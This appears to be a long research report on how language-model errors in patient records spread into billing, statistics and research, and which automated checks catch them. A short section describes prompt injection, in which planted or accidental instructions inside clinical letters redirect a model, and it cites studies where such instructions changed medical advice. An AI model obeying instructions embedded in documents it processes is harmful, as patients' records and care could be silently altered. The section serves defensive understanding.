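The models almost always kept the wording tentative, and they turned a possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. But under the US coding rule on uncertain inpatient diagnoses, one model could add a possible disease, a second could accurately repeat it as possible, and a coder could then bill for it as established.

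Liu and colleagues also found that AI-written summaries made records slightly harder for the next model to summarise. When inserted summaries made up half of the record, the next model's output scored about half a point lower on a five-point accuracy scale than when the inserted text was copied from human notes. This drop was about half the usual variation between runs. Having a model reword the copied notes made no measurable difference, so the loss came from the content of the AI summaries.

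Errors in a hospital document may be especially likely to survive because models tend to accept claims written in that format. In the study that Mount Sinai describes, researchers added a false recommendation to real discharge summaries. One summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media conversations.

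AI-written notes can also become training data for later medical models. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested medical models trained repeatedly on their own output and reported that they covered less of the variety of real disease and became less reliable at diagnosis.

### How "possible" becomes "is"

Repeated rewording can gradually remove the doubt a doctor expressed in a record. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the sentences were chosen because they contained words such as "suggests". In one report, a radiologist gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on the image. The paraphrase gave it as the cause.

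Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain when it paraphrased them once, and the share reached 40% after five passes in which it paraphrased its own output. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed in any of the models, so the two kinds of error did not cancel out. Setting the temperature to zero increased the distortion.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a typical pipeline. On complete X-ray reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences in one pass, which fits the low rate that Liu and colleagues found. Belem and colleagues also relied on a language model to judge certainty. On single sentences, the model matched the average human opinion better than most individual people did, but they have not validated it as thoroughly on whole reports.

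### Corrections that don't reach the copies

Suppose the hospital recorded the woman's diabetes as type 1 and corrected it to type 2 a week later. By then, several other systems would have the wrong code, and each would need a different fix:

| Where the copy is | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Diabetes clinic | The hospital sends an updated entry, and the clinic's software treats it as a replacement and not as a second diagnosis |
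| Insurer | The billing office submits a corrected claim |
| Research database | The next full reload replaces the row; a database that only adds new records keeps the old one |
| Family doctor | The hospital sends a new letter, and staff change the code they entered from the first one |
| Summaries based on any of these | Someone works out which summaries used the old code and produces them again |

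A corrected error can also come back. If the clinic sends the hospital a report before processing the correction, the type 1 code returns and looks like new information from a specialist. A doctor who finds the same diagnosis in two systems may then think it has been confirmed, although both entries come from the same mistake.

No study seems to have measured how often corrections reach the copies. The closest evidence is the intensive care research, where 58 of the 521 errors were statements that had been true when written. In one case, copied text stated that a patient's blood oxygen measure had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug. The measure had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug. Grattan and colleagues found more of these errors later in a patient's stay and in notes with more copied text, though both correlations were weak.

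The doctors who copied those statements had the current information in the same record. Another organisation that receives a copy often has nothing in its own record to show that the copy is out of date, so the error is probably more likely to remain there.

### Four steps at 97%

Errors also accumulate when every step is fairly accurate. Suppose a record passes through four steps and each one keeps 97% of the facts right. If a fact that goes wrong stays wrong, the share still right at the end is:

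0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885, or 88.5%

A record with 30 facts would end up with an average of 3.4 wrong. The chance that all 30 are right is:

0.885³⁰ ≈ 0.026, or less than 3%

Some of these steps are less than 97% accurate. In the tests on discharge letters at University Hospital Essen, only laboratory values reached that level.

Engineers sometimes replace a chain of programs with a single model so that errors don't compound from one step to the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave this as a reason for doing so in *FHIR-GPT Enhances Health Interoperability with Large Language Models*. But their system still used five separate prompts for each medicine, covering the drug, route, timing, dose and reason, and errors also compound across these fields. The system got each field right more than 90% of the time. If each was right exactly 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be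 right in only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of entries.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, provide measurements to compare with the formula. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields of work, such as accounting ledgers and recipes. In each round trip, a model made a complex edit and then had to reverse it, so a perfect model would return the original document. The researchers scored how much of the content survived. This table compares their results for three models with the prediction from multiplying the first round trip's score:

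| Model | After 1 round trip | After 4, measured | After 4, predicted | After 10, measured | After 10, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 80.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 82.0% | 79.1% | 71.5% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 64.1% | 39.4% |

Multiplication gives nearly the right answer for the most accurate model after four round trips, but it overstates the loss for all three models after ten. This is probably because a model damages early on the parts that are difficult for it, while the easier parts survive every pass. A single accuracy figure for all facts hides this difference.

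The test did not include patient records, and each round trip consisted of two edits, so the figures don't transfer directly to hospitals. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' response to discussion of their paper, describes the work as a stress test and points out that real products can reduce the losses by checking the output between steps. Newer models have also come out since then.

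The type of conversion also affects how much information is lost. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. On news articles, the models lost facts about five times as fast through Thai as through French. One chain through Thai turned a story about a lorry driver's fine into one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. By analogy, a pipeline may lose little when it moves data between two similar formats and much more when it condenses free text.

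### The same mistake in thousands of records

The calculation for 30 facts assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster, as fabrications do in clinical notes. In the extreme case, all the errors could fall in the same 11.5% of records and leave the rest correct.

A model can also repeat the same error across many patients. For example, a heart clinic might use "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and a model might read it as multiple sclerosis. If 2,000 letters contain the abbreviation, up to 2,000 patients could get the same false diagnosis. Twenty human coders might make as many mistakes in total, but their mistakes would vary, and one of them would probably phone the clinic to ask what "MS" meant. In research data, 2,000 identical mistakes look like a real finding because they don't partly cancel out, as varied mistakes do.

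If many hospitals use the same model, they can all make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a theoretical argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that sharing one model makes institutions' errors perfectly correlated, which removes the benefit of having many separate decision-makers. In practice, hospitals' notes and prompts differ, so the correlation would be less than perfect.

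There is reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, even if it comes from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, which were not about patient records. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

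As with a bad conversion rule, one change to the prompt or lookup table can stop a repeated error, but the records the pipeline has already sent out still need correcting.

Later steps can also repair an error or hide it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the second model left out most of the false diagnoses, which protected the next reader. But suppose the extraction step gives the woman's glucose in the wrong unit, as 219 mmol/L. Any clinician who saw that figure would recognise the mistake. If a later summary replaces it with "very high glucose", a reader would notice nothing odd, because that is plausible for a patient with new diabetes.

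### Instructions inside a document

A language model receives its instructions and the document it should process as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. A model may therefore follow a sentence in an incoming letter as a command.

A model could mistake a note between clinicians for an instruction. For example, a consultant might write "please disregard the previous medication list" to a colleague, and a model could respond by leaving the list out. Someone could also plant an instruction deliberately, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, treats it as a threat to models already in use.

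The experimental evidence comes from related tasks. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, inserted instructions changed the models' advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* examined hidden instructions given to models that interpret medical images. In record conversion, which neither study tested, a model that follows an inserted instruction could alter an entry that other systems then copy. Limiting what the model can change, for example by letting it fill only certain fields, would reduce the damage.

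### Why so few cases are public

The London case seems to be the only published one in which someone traced a language model's false entry from the record to another organisation's action, though the link to that action is presumed. The known harm was one evening's worry and an unnecessary invitation.

Other reports describe errors at the point of entry. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers findings by Healthwatch England, which represents patients, about tools that turn consultations into notes. *英國NHS警告：AI醫療記錄系統出錯，誤記藥物與診斷恐危及病人安全* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, describes a tool that recorded "no demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating of the nerves, as serious nerve damage, which alarmed the patient. Neither report examines whether the errors spread to other systems.

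The small number of cases is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. To trace one, someone has to notice that an entry is wrong, find out that software wrote it and work out which other systems used it. Most records get no such investigation, and a wrong entry with no record of its origin looks like an ordinary human mistake. Wrong entries of all kinds are common. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which up to 25% of patients found errors in their own records, but nobody knows what share of all wrong entries comes from language models.

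The London patient found the error in his record by luck. He was young and healthy, so the invitation made no sense to him. He already had a blood test booked for the next day, the nurse asked about the diagnosis, and the entry still had its AI label. An older man who really had diabetes, but whose record contained the same false angina diagnosis, would have received the same invitation and had no reason to question it.

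## What do these errors do to payment, statistics and research?

The false diabetes code in London affected one man, but codes also feed into totals, such as an insurer's payments or a count of people with a disease. One wrong code barely changes a total, but a small error rate across a whole database can change it a lot. In payment, the errors may also be biased in one direction, because some codes bring in more money than others.

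### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Many older Americans get their Medicare coverage through a private plan, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the plan a monthly amount for each member and raises it for members who are more ill. To do this, software adds a number for the member's age and sex to a number for each group of serious diagnoses recorded in the previous year. The result is a risk score, and 1.0 represents the average patient in traditional Medicare. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) sets two corrections for 2027:

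Final score = (age and sex + diagnoses) ÷ 1.079 × (1 − 0.059)

The division keeps the average at 1.0 as coding habits and the population change. The 5.9% cut accounts for private plans recording more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does.

Sepsis (A41.9), a life-threatening reaction to infection, adds 0.500 to the risk score of an older person living at home, while a urinary tract infection (N39.0) adds nothing. These values come from the official 2026 tables, according to HCC Buddy's *An AI hit 91% predicting ICD categories* (2026), and CMS is keeping the same model for 2027. The two corrections reduce the 0.500 to 0.436, so if the base payment were $1,000 a month, a sepsis code would bring the plan about $5,230 more over the year.

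Some doctors write "urosepsis", which can mean either a urinary tract infection or sepsis, and US coding rules require the coder to ask which one the doctor meant. A model that chooses A41.9 (sepsis) without asking may produce a valid but wrong code worth thousands of dollars.

The same code can raise a hospital's payment. Hospitals receive a fixed sum per stay, which is higher if the patient has complications, and Norwood's *Calendar Year 2024 CMS HCC to CC/MCC Crosswalk* (2024) lists sepsis codes among the major complications.

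Some scoring methods count this mistake as a correct answer. HCC Buddy examined a June 2026 preprint in which a model sorted hospital stays into seven diagnosis categories. The model was right 87.69% of the time under strict scoring and 91.45% under a looser rule that accepted related conditions, such as sepsis when the correct answer was a urinary tract infection.

### Coding followed the money before language models

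Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors per service, so an extra diagnosis usually earns them nothing. Shing and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Geruso and Layton, which found that private Medicare plans generate risk scores 6% to 16% higher than traditional Medicare would. The 5.9% cut to plans' scores roughly cancels the low end of that range. At the high end, a plan's score would still be about 9% higher (1.16 × 0.941 ≈ 1.09). The cut is the same for every plan, so it also penalises those that code cautiously, as several insurers and other commenters told CMS.

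Auditors have found that many codes lack support, though the rate depends on which codes they pick. HHS OIG, the US health department's watchdog, checked diagnoses it considered high-risk at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama for 2018 and 2019. Medical records did not support the codes in 247 of 271 sampled cases. In a broader audit of plans for individuals and small employers, CMS confirmed 8,507 of 9,637 entries in the sepsis category for 2024, or 88%. Neither audit separated codes suggested by software from codes chosen by people.

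According to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, the number of Medicare hospital stays billed at the highest severity rose almost 20% between 2014 and 2019. Any study of AI billing tools therefore has to separate their effect from a trend that was already under way.

### Have AI tools raised the bills?

The most detailed evidence comes from insurers, who have a financial interest in the answer. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) presents an analysis by the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers' data company of hospital claims from plans with about 62 million members. One finding concerned anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, a secondary diagnosis that can raise the payment for a maternity stay.

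| Hospitals | Stays coded with anaemia, spring 2022 | Early 2025 | Stays with a transfusion, spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first group of hospitals tripled its anaemia coding while transfusions rose by only 0.4 points. At one hospital system with especially fast growth, an insurer's audit found that fewer than 20% of the coded maternity cases met the clinical criteria.

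Better record-keeping could explain part of the rise. These hospitals started at half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. The study also did not count treatment with iron, which doctors use for much of this anaemia. But the hospitals' rate rose well above the others', and recording missed cases doesn't explain the audit result.

The evidence that AI caused the rise is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI tools, so they inferred a link from timing, surveys and press releases. They report that coding of complex cases rose by 13 points at the 10% of hospitals where it grew fastest and by 4 points elsewhere. Some gap was inevitable because they chose the first group for its growth.

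In a second analysis, in September 2026, insurers put the added cost of more complex coding at $942 million (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). About 70% of that cost came from secondary diagnoses, and the insurers argued that some of these can rest on a single laboratory value, which software finds easily (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*).

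Vendors reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association argues that patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. Its measure of how ill inpatients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. Sicker patients could explain a slow, general rise, but hardly one diagnosis tripling in three years at some hospitals and staying flat at the rest. The association also notes that insurers have faced lawsuits for inflating their own members' diagnoses.

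Insurers' figures need checking too. In *Affordability and medical claims integrity* (Marty and Sobel, 2026), BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee summarises its maternity data from 2021 to 2025 as more diagnoses and fewer treatments. Anaemia diagnoses rose from 4.6% to 7.1% of stays, and the share of diagnosed patients who had a transfusion fell from 8% to 6.5%. But the number of transfusions per 10,000 stays rose from 37 to 46, far more slowly than diagnoses, which rose from 460 to 710.

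The same presentation reports 7% more cases of sepsis with major complications and an average stay 1.1 days shorter. Extra mild cases can't explain the whole drop in average stay, because the added patients would have had to stay almost 17 days less than the others, and most sepsis stays are shorter than that. Fewer long hospital stays for COVID-19 after 2021 may also have contributed.

The best-designed study concerns AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at UCSF Health in San Francisco and compared changes among those who adopted a scribe and those who did not. Adopters billed slightly more per visit, and their total billing rose by the equivalent of about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. Insurers did not reject more of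 their claims. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the increase came from extra work. The researchers could not tell whether the rest came from accurate coding or inflated billing.

Other estimates are higher and less reliable. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites one health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF figure. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points from 2018 to 2024 at six systems with AI scribes. But that study had no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were widely used, and the billing rules changed in 2021.

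Some insurers have already responded. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many high-level visit claims by one level unless the notes clearly support them (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, *Policy brief*, 2025). A doctor who codes a complicated visit correctly but documents it briefly can lose money under this rule.

### How a 2% error rate spoils a research cohort

Researchers often build a cohort, the group of patients they will study, by searching a database for a diagnosis. Suppose 2% of 100,000 patients have a disease, and the coding has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease) and 98% specificity (it leaves out 98% of those who don't).

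| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the database | 1,800 | 1,960 | 3,760 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 96,040 | 96,240 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The database shows a prevalence of 3.8%, almost twice the true figure, and only 48% of the flagged patients have the disease. There are so many healthy patients that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the sick patients flagged correctly, even though nearly all the sick patients are flagged.

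Any finding about the cohort then describes a mixture of people with and without the disease. If 20% of people with the disease go into hospital each year, compared with 5% of those without it, the cohort's rate would be about 12%. A drug that works only on the disease would also look about half as effective as it is.

Finding more of the true cases barely helps, since even with perfect sensitivity only 51% of the flagged patients would have the disease. Raising specificity to 99.8% instead would bring the share to 90%. The share also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. In a specialist clinic where 20% have it, about 92% of the patients flagged by the original coding would have the disease, so accuracy measured there is a poor guide to accuracy across a whole hospital.

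Researchers who know both error rates can correct the prevalence:

True prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.0176 ÷ 0.88 = 2%

The formula corrects the total but can't identify the 1,960 patients who were wrongly included. Its result is also easily distorted by a small error in the assumed specificity. If the real specificity were 98.5% and researchers assumed 98%, they would calculate a prevalence of 1.4%.

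The audited hospital system coded anaemia in 23.5% of maternity stays in 2024. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of stays involved anaemia, and at least four in five patients in a cohort built from that code would not have had it.

### New software that looks like a new trend

A change in the coding process can look like a change in health. If a hospital switches models and specificity falls from 98% to 97%, with everything else the same, the recorded prevalence rises from 3.8% to 4.7%, an increase of about a quarter. A switch can also lower the count. On the Vals AI coding benchmark, where most errors were missed diagnoses, Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost 14 points below Claude Opus 5, so a hospital that upgraded might see an apparent decline in some diseases.

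Changing a model's prompt can be enough to create a false trend in disease rates. In Shing and colleagues' study, the same model coding the same public outpatient notes scored an F1 of 50.7 against human codes when told to code as little as possible and 27.5 when told to code as much as possible. The researchers did not calculate disease rates, so the size of the false trend is unknown.

Official changes to codes and rules cause similar jumps, but researchers can allow for them because the dates are published. A vendor may change a prompt at any time without telling the people who later analyse the data, so detecting the resulting jumps depends on monitoring. No published study seems to have compared disease rates before and after a hospital changed its language model.

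The childbirth figures show what a false trend might look like in national statistics. A health department that counted codes at the fast-growing hospitals would conclude that anaemia after childbirth had tripled in three years. It might fund a prevention programme, and if the hospitals later tightened their coding, the programme would appear to have worked.

### Errors that differ between hospitals or groups of patients

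If errors affect every group equally, real differences between groups usually look smaller. Unequal errors can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 2% of patients at each of two hospitals have a disease and both hospitals' coding finds 90% of them, but the coding has 98% specificity at the first hospital and 99.5% at the second. The first will record a prevalence of 3.8% and the second 2.3%, so the disease will look about 64% more common at the first hospital.

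The Taiwanese researchers and Shing and colleagues both found that coding differs between hospitals. Researchers who compare treatments at two hospitals could mistake a difference in coding for an effect of the treatment.

The South Australian tool was least accurate in psychiatric care and among patients with several complex illnesses, so research on those patients would rely on less accurate data.

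Much less is known about ethnicity, sex and language. A model could easily do worse on patients with shorter notes, or on notes written through an interpreter. If depression were equally common in two groups but the model found 90% of cases in one and 60% in the other, depression would seem a third less common in the second group, leaving false positives aside. No published study seems to have measured how a language model's record-coding errors differ by ethnicity, sex or language. The UCSF study adjusted for ethnicity and interpreter need, but it measured billing, which can't show whether the codes were right.

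### Coded records as training data

Hospitals' past codes often become training data for new coding software, and some of those codes now come from earlier software. Shing and colleagues describe the codes in one of their five datasets, outpatient records from several hospitals, as coming from mixed sources that may include AI assistance. The model gained most from matching the existing coding style on this dataset, and some of that gain may come from imitating another program.

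Payment incentives could pass from one model to the next in the same way. A model trained on the audited hospital system's records would learn to assign an anaemia code for a slightly low blood count after childbirth. If developers then tested it on more records from that system, it would score well, because the codes used to score it would contain the same mistake.

So far, the evidence for such a loop comes from experiments in which models trained on their own output. Nobody seems to have followed records from a working hospital pipeline into another model's training and measured the damage. That would require knowing which codes came from software, and many databases don't store that information.

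## Which errors can software catch, and which pass every check?

Suppose the hospital's software converts one more note about the woman with pneumonia and makes four mistakes. All of the details are invented:

| Doctor's note | Entry in the converted record | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | SNOMED CT 233604005 | This code does not exist; pneumonia is 233604007 |
| "New T2DM, start metformin" | SNOMED CT 46635009, active | A real code, but for type 1 diabetes |
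| "No heart failure" | SNOMED CT 84114007, active | The correct code for heart failure, which she doesn't have |
| "Anaphylaxis to penicillin 2011" | None | The allergy is missing |

The missing allergy is the most dangerous of the four, because doctors often treat pneumonia with penicillins. It is also the hardest for software to notice:

| Check | Nonexistent code | Type 1 for type 2 | False heart failure | Missing allergy |
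|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the format requires an allergy section |
| Code lookup | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Plausibility rules | Already caught | Caught if a rule links type 1 diabetes to insulin | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison with the notes | Already caught | Usually caught | Usually caught | Often passes |
| Conversion there and back | Already caught | Caught if a fixed table converts the code back | Caught | Depends on the format |
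| Agreement between models | Already caught | Caught unless both models make the mistake | Caught unless both models make the mistake | Often passes |
| Monitoring of code frequencies | Already caught | Visible only if it happens often | Visible only if it happens often | Visible only if it happens often |

### Checks that need only the output

Format validation, code lookup and plausibility rules are practical to run on every record because they don't involve reading the notes. The official FHIR validator checks, for example, that an entry has its required fields and that each value is of the right type. Brens and colleagues designed a system that, like Shen's, returns the validator's error messages to the model for repair. The woman's three entries are all well formed, so they pass.

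Some formats can expose an omission. The International Patient Summary, a FHIR format for the most important facts about a patient, requires an allergy section, so a record without one fails. But to fill the section, a model may write "no known allergies", which is worse than leaving the section out. Shen's repair loop had the same weakness when it accepted only "true" for checks that nobody had done. The requirement also doesn't catch a model that lists only two of a patient's three allergies.

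Software can reject the SNOMED CT code 233604005 because its last digit doesn't match the check-digit formula. If a model guessed that digit at random, one invented code in ten would still pass, so the software also has to look up the code in a current copy of the vocabulary. FHIR allows a short description beside each code, which software can compare with the official name. If the model wrote "type 2 diabetes" beside 46635009, the code for type 1 diabetes, the mismatch would reveal the error. If the model misread the note and wrote "type 1 diabetes" beside that code, the description and code would match, and the comparison would miss the error.

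Plausibility rules flag combinations that are impossible or very unlikely, such as a diagnosis dated before the patient's birth or a daily metformin dose of 5,000 mg, about twice the maximum. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, so a rule could flag the woman's record, which lists only metformin, but it would also flag everyone whose medicine list is incomplete. No sensible rule would flag heart failure in a 61-year-old.

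Plausibility rules are better at catching typing errors than language model errors. A misplaced decimal point often produces an absurd value, but a model fills a gap with something likely, which the rules let through. Marfoglia and colleagues propose using a language model to look for incompatible medicines and implausible laboratory values, but they don't measure how many errors it would catch.

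### Comparing the output with the notes

Software can catch the false heart failure only by comparing the entry with the note. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that makes this kind of comparison without a language model. It breaks both the summary and the patient's record into small statements, each with a clinical item, an attribute, a value and a time. It then pairs each summary statement with the most similar one in the record and applies fixed rules. One rule compares numbers and units, another the order of events, and another whether both statements affirm or deny the finding. The rule on affirming or denying would catch an entry of "heart failure" when the note reads "no heart failure".

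They tested the program on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries and reported an F1 score of 0.856. Pator cites this as the score for detecting fabrications, but it measures how well the program recognised statements that the record did support. The paper's other figures make it possible to reconstruct the full results:

| | Program accepted | Program flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record supports the statement | 2,340 | 502 | 2,842 |
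| Record does not support it | 288 | 656 | 944 |

The program caught 656 of the 944 unsupported statements (69%), and 57% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of about 0.62.

Even this figure is uncertain. A quarter of the statements lacked support, yet two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the records, so many of the unsupported statements may have been trivial. Zeba and colleagues also report that removing any one rule lowered recall. This contradicts their description of the method, in which a statement counts as supported only if it passes every rule, so removing a rule could only let more statements through. The paper is therefore poor evidence of how much each rule contributes.

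A language model can also do the comparing, and researchers then call it a judge. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to split a summary into statements, retrieve up to 50 related facts for each from the patient's notes and decide whether the notes supported it. In one example, the summary said a patient was put on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact flagged this because the nursing notes showed that doctors had ventilated the patient for a procedure. Fixed rules would struggle to catch that error, since every item in the sentence appears in the record and only the cause is wrong.

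Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, three to each statement. On sentences from machine-written summaries, the software VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the same sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact does better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software. It is easier to agree with a consensus than with an individual, whose mistakes also count as disagreements.

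When most statements are correct, overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker catches errors, since one that approved everything would still agree with the clinicians most of the time. When at least one clinician had marked a statement "not supported", all three agreed only about a third of the time. The clinicians' judgments are therefore least certain for the statements that matter most for safety. Like any comparison with the notes, VeriFact also misses errors already in them.

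*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined how many warnings a checker has to raise to catch most errors. It used documents with known errors to set the threshold at which GPT-5-mini flags a sentence. Across five kinds of medical text, the checker flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the fabrications. GPT-5 had labelled those fabrications, but on 46 documents labelled by clinicians, the checker still flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences.

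Comparison also works for billing codes, by checking whether the note justifies the code. The checking step by Yuan and colleagues usually weighs a few dozen neighbouring codes. Adding more neighbours makes it more likely that the right code is included, but it also adds near misses that can mislead the model.

### Why omissions are harder to find

Software can check for fabrications by looking up each sentence of the output in the notes. An omission leaves no sentence to look up, so the checker has to go through the whole record, decide which facts belong in the output and search for each one there.

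In the same study by Bedi and colleagues, the checker had to show the reader 62% to 72% of the original sentences to find about 90% of the omissions in long documents. For one hospital's discharge summaries, that meant an average of 236 sentences, almost seven times the length of the summary. For short texts, the share was 26% to 29%.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of notes based on consultation transcripts. Each pair contained a correct note and a copy with one error, either an added or altered statement or a missing fact. The study measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score, where guessing would achieve 0.5. Results for eight versions of the judge ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

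Hospitals don't have a correct copy to compare a note with, so Fox and colleagues also tested the judges on single notes. When told to look for missing information and answer yes or no, a judge flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and using software to optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

Giving the judge more to look for worked better. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then checks whether each fact is there. In another, a single prompt tells the judge to do both steps and allows it more reasoning. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission:

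| Method | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list, then check | 74 | 226 | 19 |
| Both steps in one prompt | 111 | 189 | 43 |

Both methods miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact appeared twice in the note and only one mention is gone, though some of those losses are harmless. The lead author works at Composo, whose own production judge was among those tested and scored 0.52 on omissions. That result is fairly credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a failure of its own judge, but the two better methods need independent testing. Hospital records are also much longer than consultation transcripts.

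Deciding which facts matter is also difficult. When two leading models graded the importance of the same facts, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66. A hospital that wants software to look for omissions therefore has to specify which facts must never be missing.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, avoid writing such criteria by learning from past summaries. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict whether doctors had included a given sentence from the notes in their summary of the stay. For a new summary, the program takes the 100 sentences the model ranks highest and has a language model check whether the summary covers them. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

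Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that relied on a language model to judge importance. The review can't measure how many omissions both systems missed. Learning from doctors' habits could also make the system miss the woman's allergy. Discharge summaries usually list allergies in their own section, so a model trained on the narrative section may learn that doctors leave them out of it.

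A simpler check can work better for allergies. If the hospital's system already stores the allergy as a separate entry, ordinary software can list the allergies before and after conversion and flag any that are missing. Both lists need standard codes, because a comparison of names could treat "metformin 500mg" and "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet" as different medicines. The woman's allergy appears only in free text, so a program would first have to extract it and could make the same mistake as the original model.

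Hospitals can also test a pipeline on artificial patient records whose facts the designers chose in advance. Park and colleagues built artificial records that physicians could barely tell from real ones. Even the best of ten models missed about half of the relevant findings when summarising these charts. A hospital could add penicillin allergies to a few hundred artificial records and run them through the pipeline before each update. This would show how often the pipeline drops an allergy, but not which real patients it has affected.

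### Converting the record back

Software can also convert the output back to its original form and look for differences, as Yoon did with diagnosis codes. If the original says "T2DM" and the output is 46635009, a fixed table turns the code back into "type 1 diabetes", which reveals the conflict. A conflict between "heart failure" and "no heart failure" shows up the same way. So does a missing allergy, if the conversion is supposed to preserve everything. A summary is supposed to leave out most of the notes, so missing information is not evidence of an error.

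Converting a record back and comparing it with the original is a riskier check if a model does the return conversion. If a model has misread a heart clinic's "MS" (mitral stenosis) as multiple sclerosis, a return conversion that abbreviates the name produces "MS" again, and the check misses the error. The check can also flag harmless losses as errors, because the original wording can't be recovered from a coarser vocabulary. No study seems to have measured how many errors in patient records this check catches.

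### When the checker resembles the writer

Comparing two models' results for each record catches errors that only one of them makes. Suppose each model gets 10% of codes wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of codes. But difficult notes are difficult for both, so the true figure might be 5%. If the models chose the same wrong code in 60% of those cases, as the models in Kim and colleagues' tests did, they would agree on a wrong code for 3% of all codes, and the comparison would miss those errors.

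Running one model several times is an even weaker check. In Fox and colleagues' main test, the judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time across repeat runs, although they could hardly detect omissions. Consistent answers show only that a model reads a note the same way each time, and that reading may be wrong.

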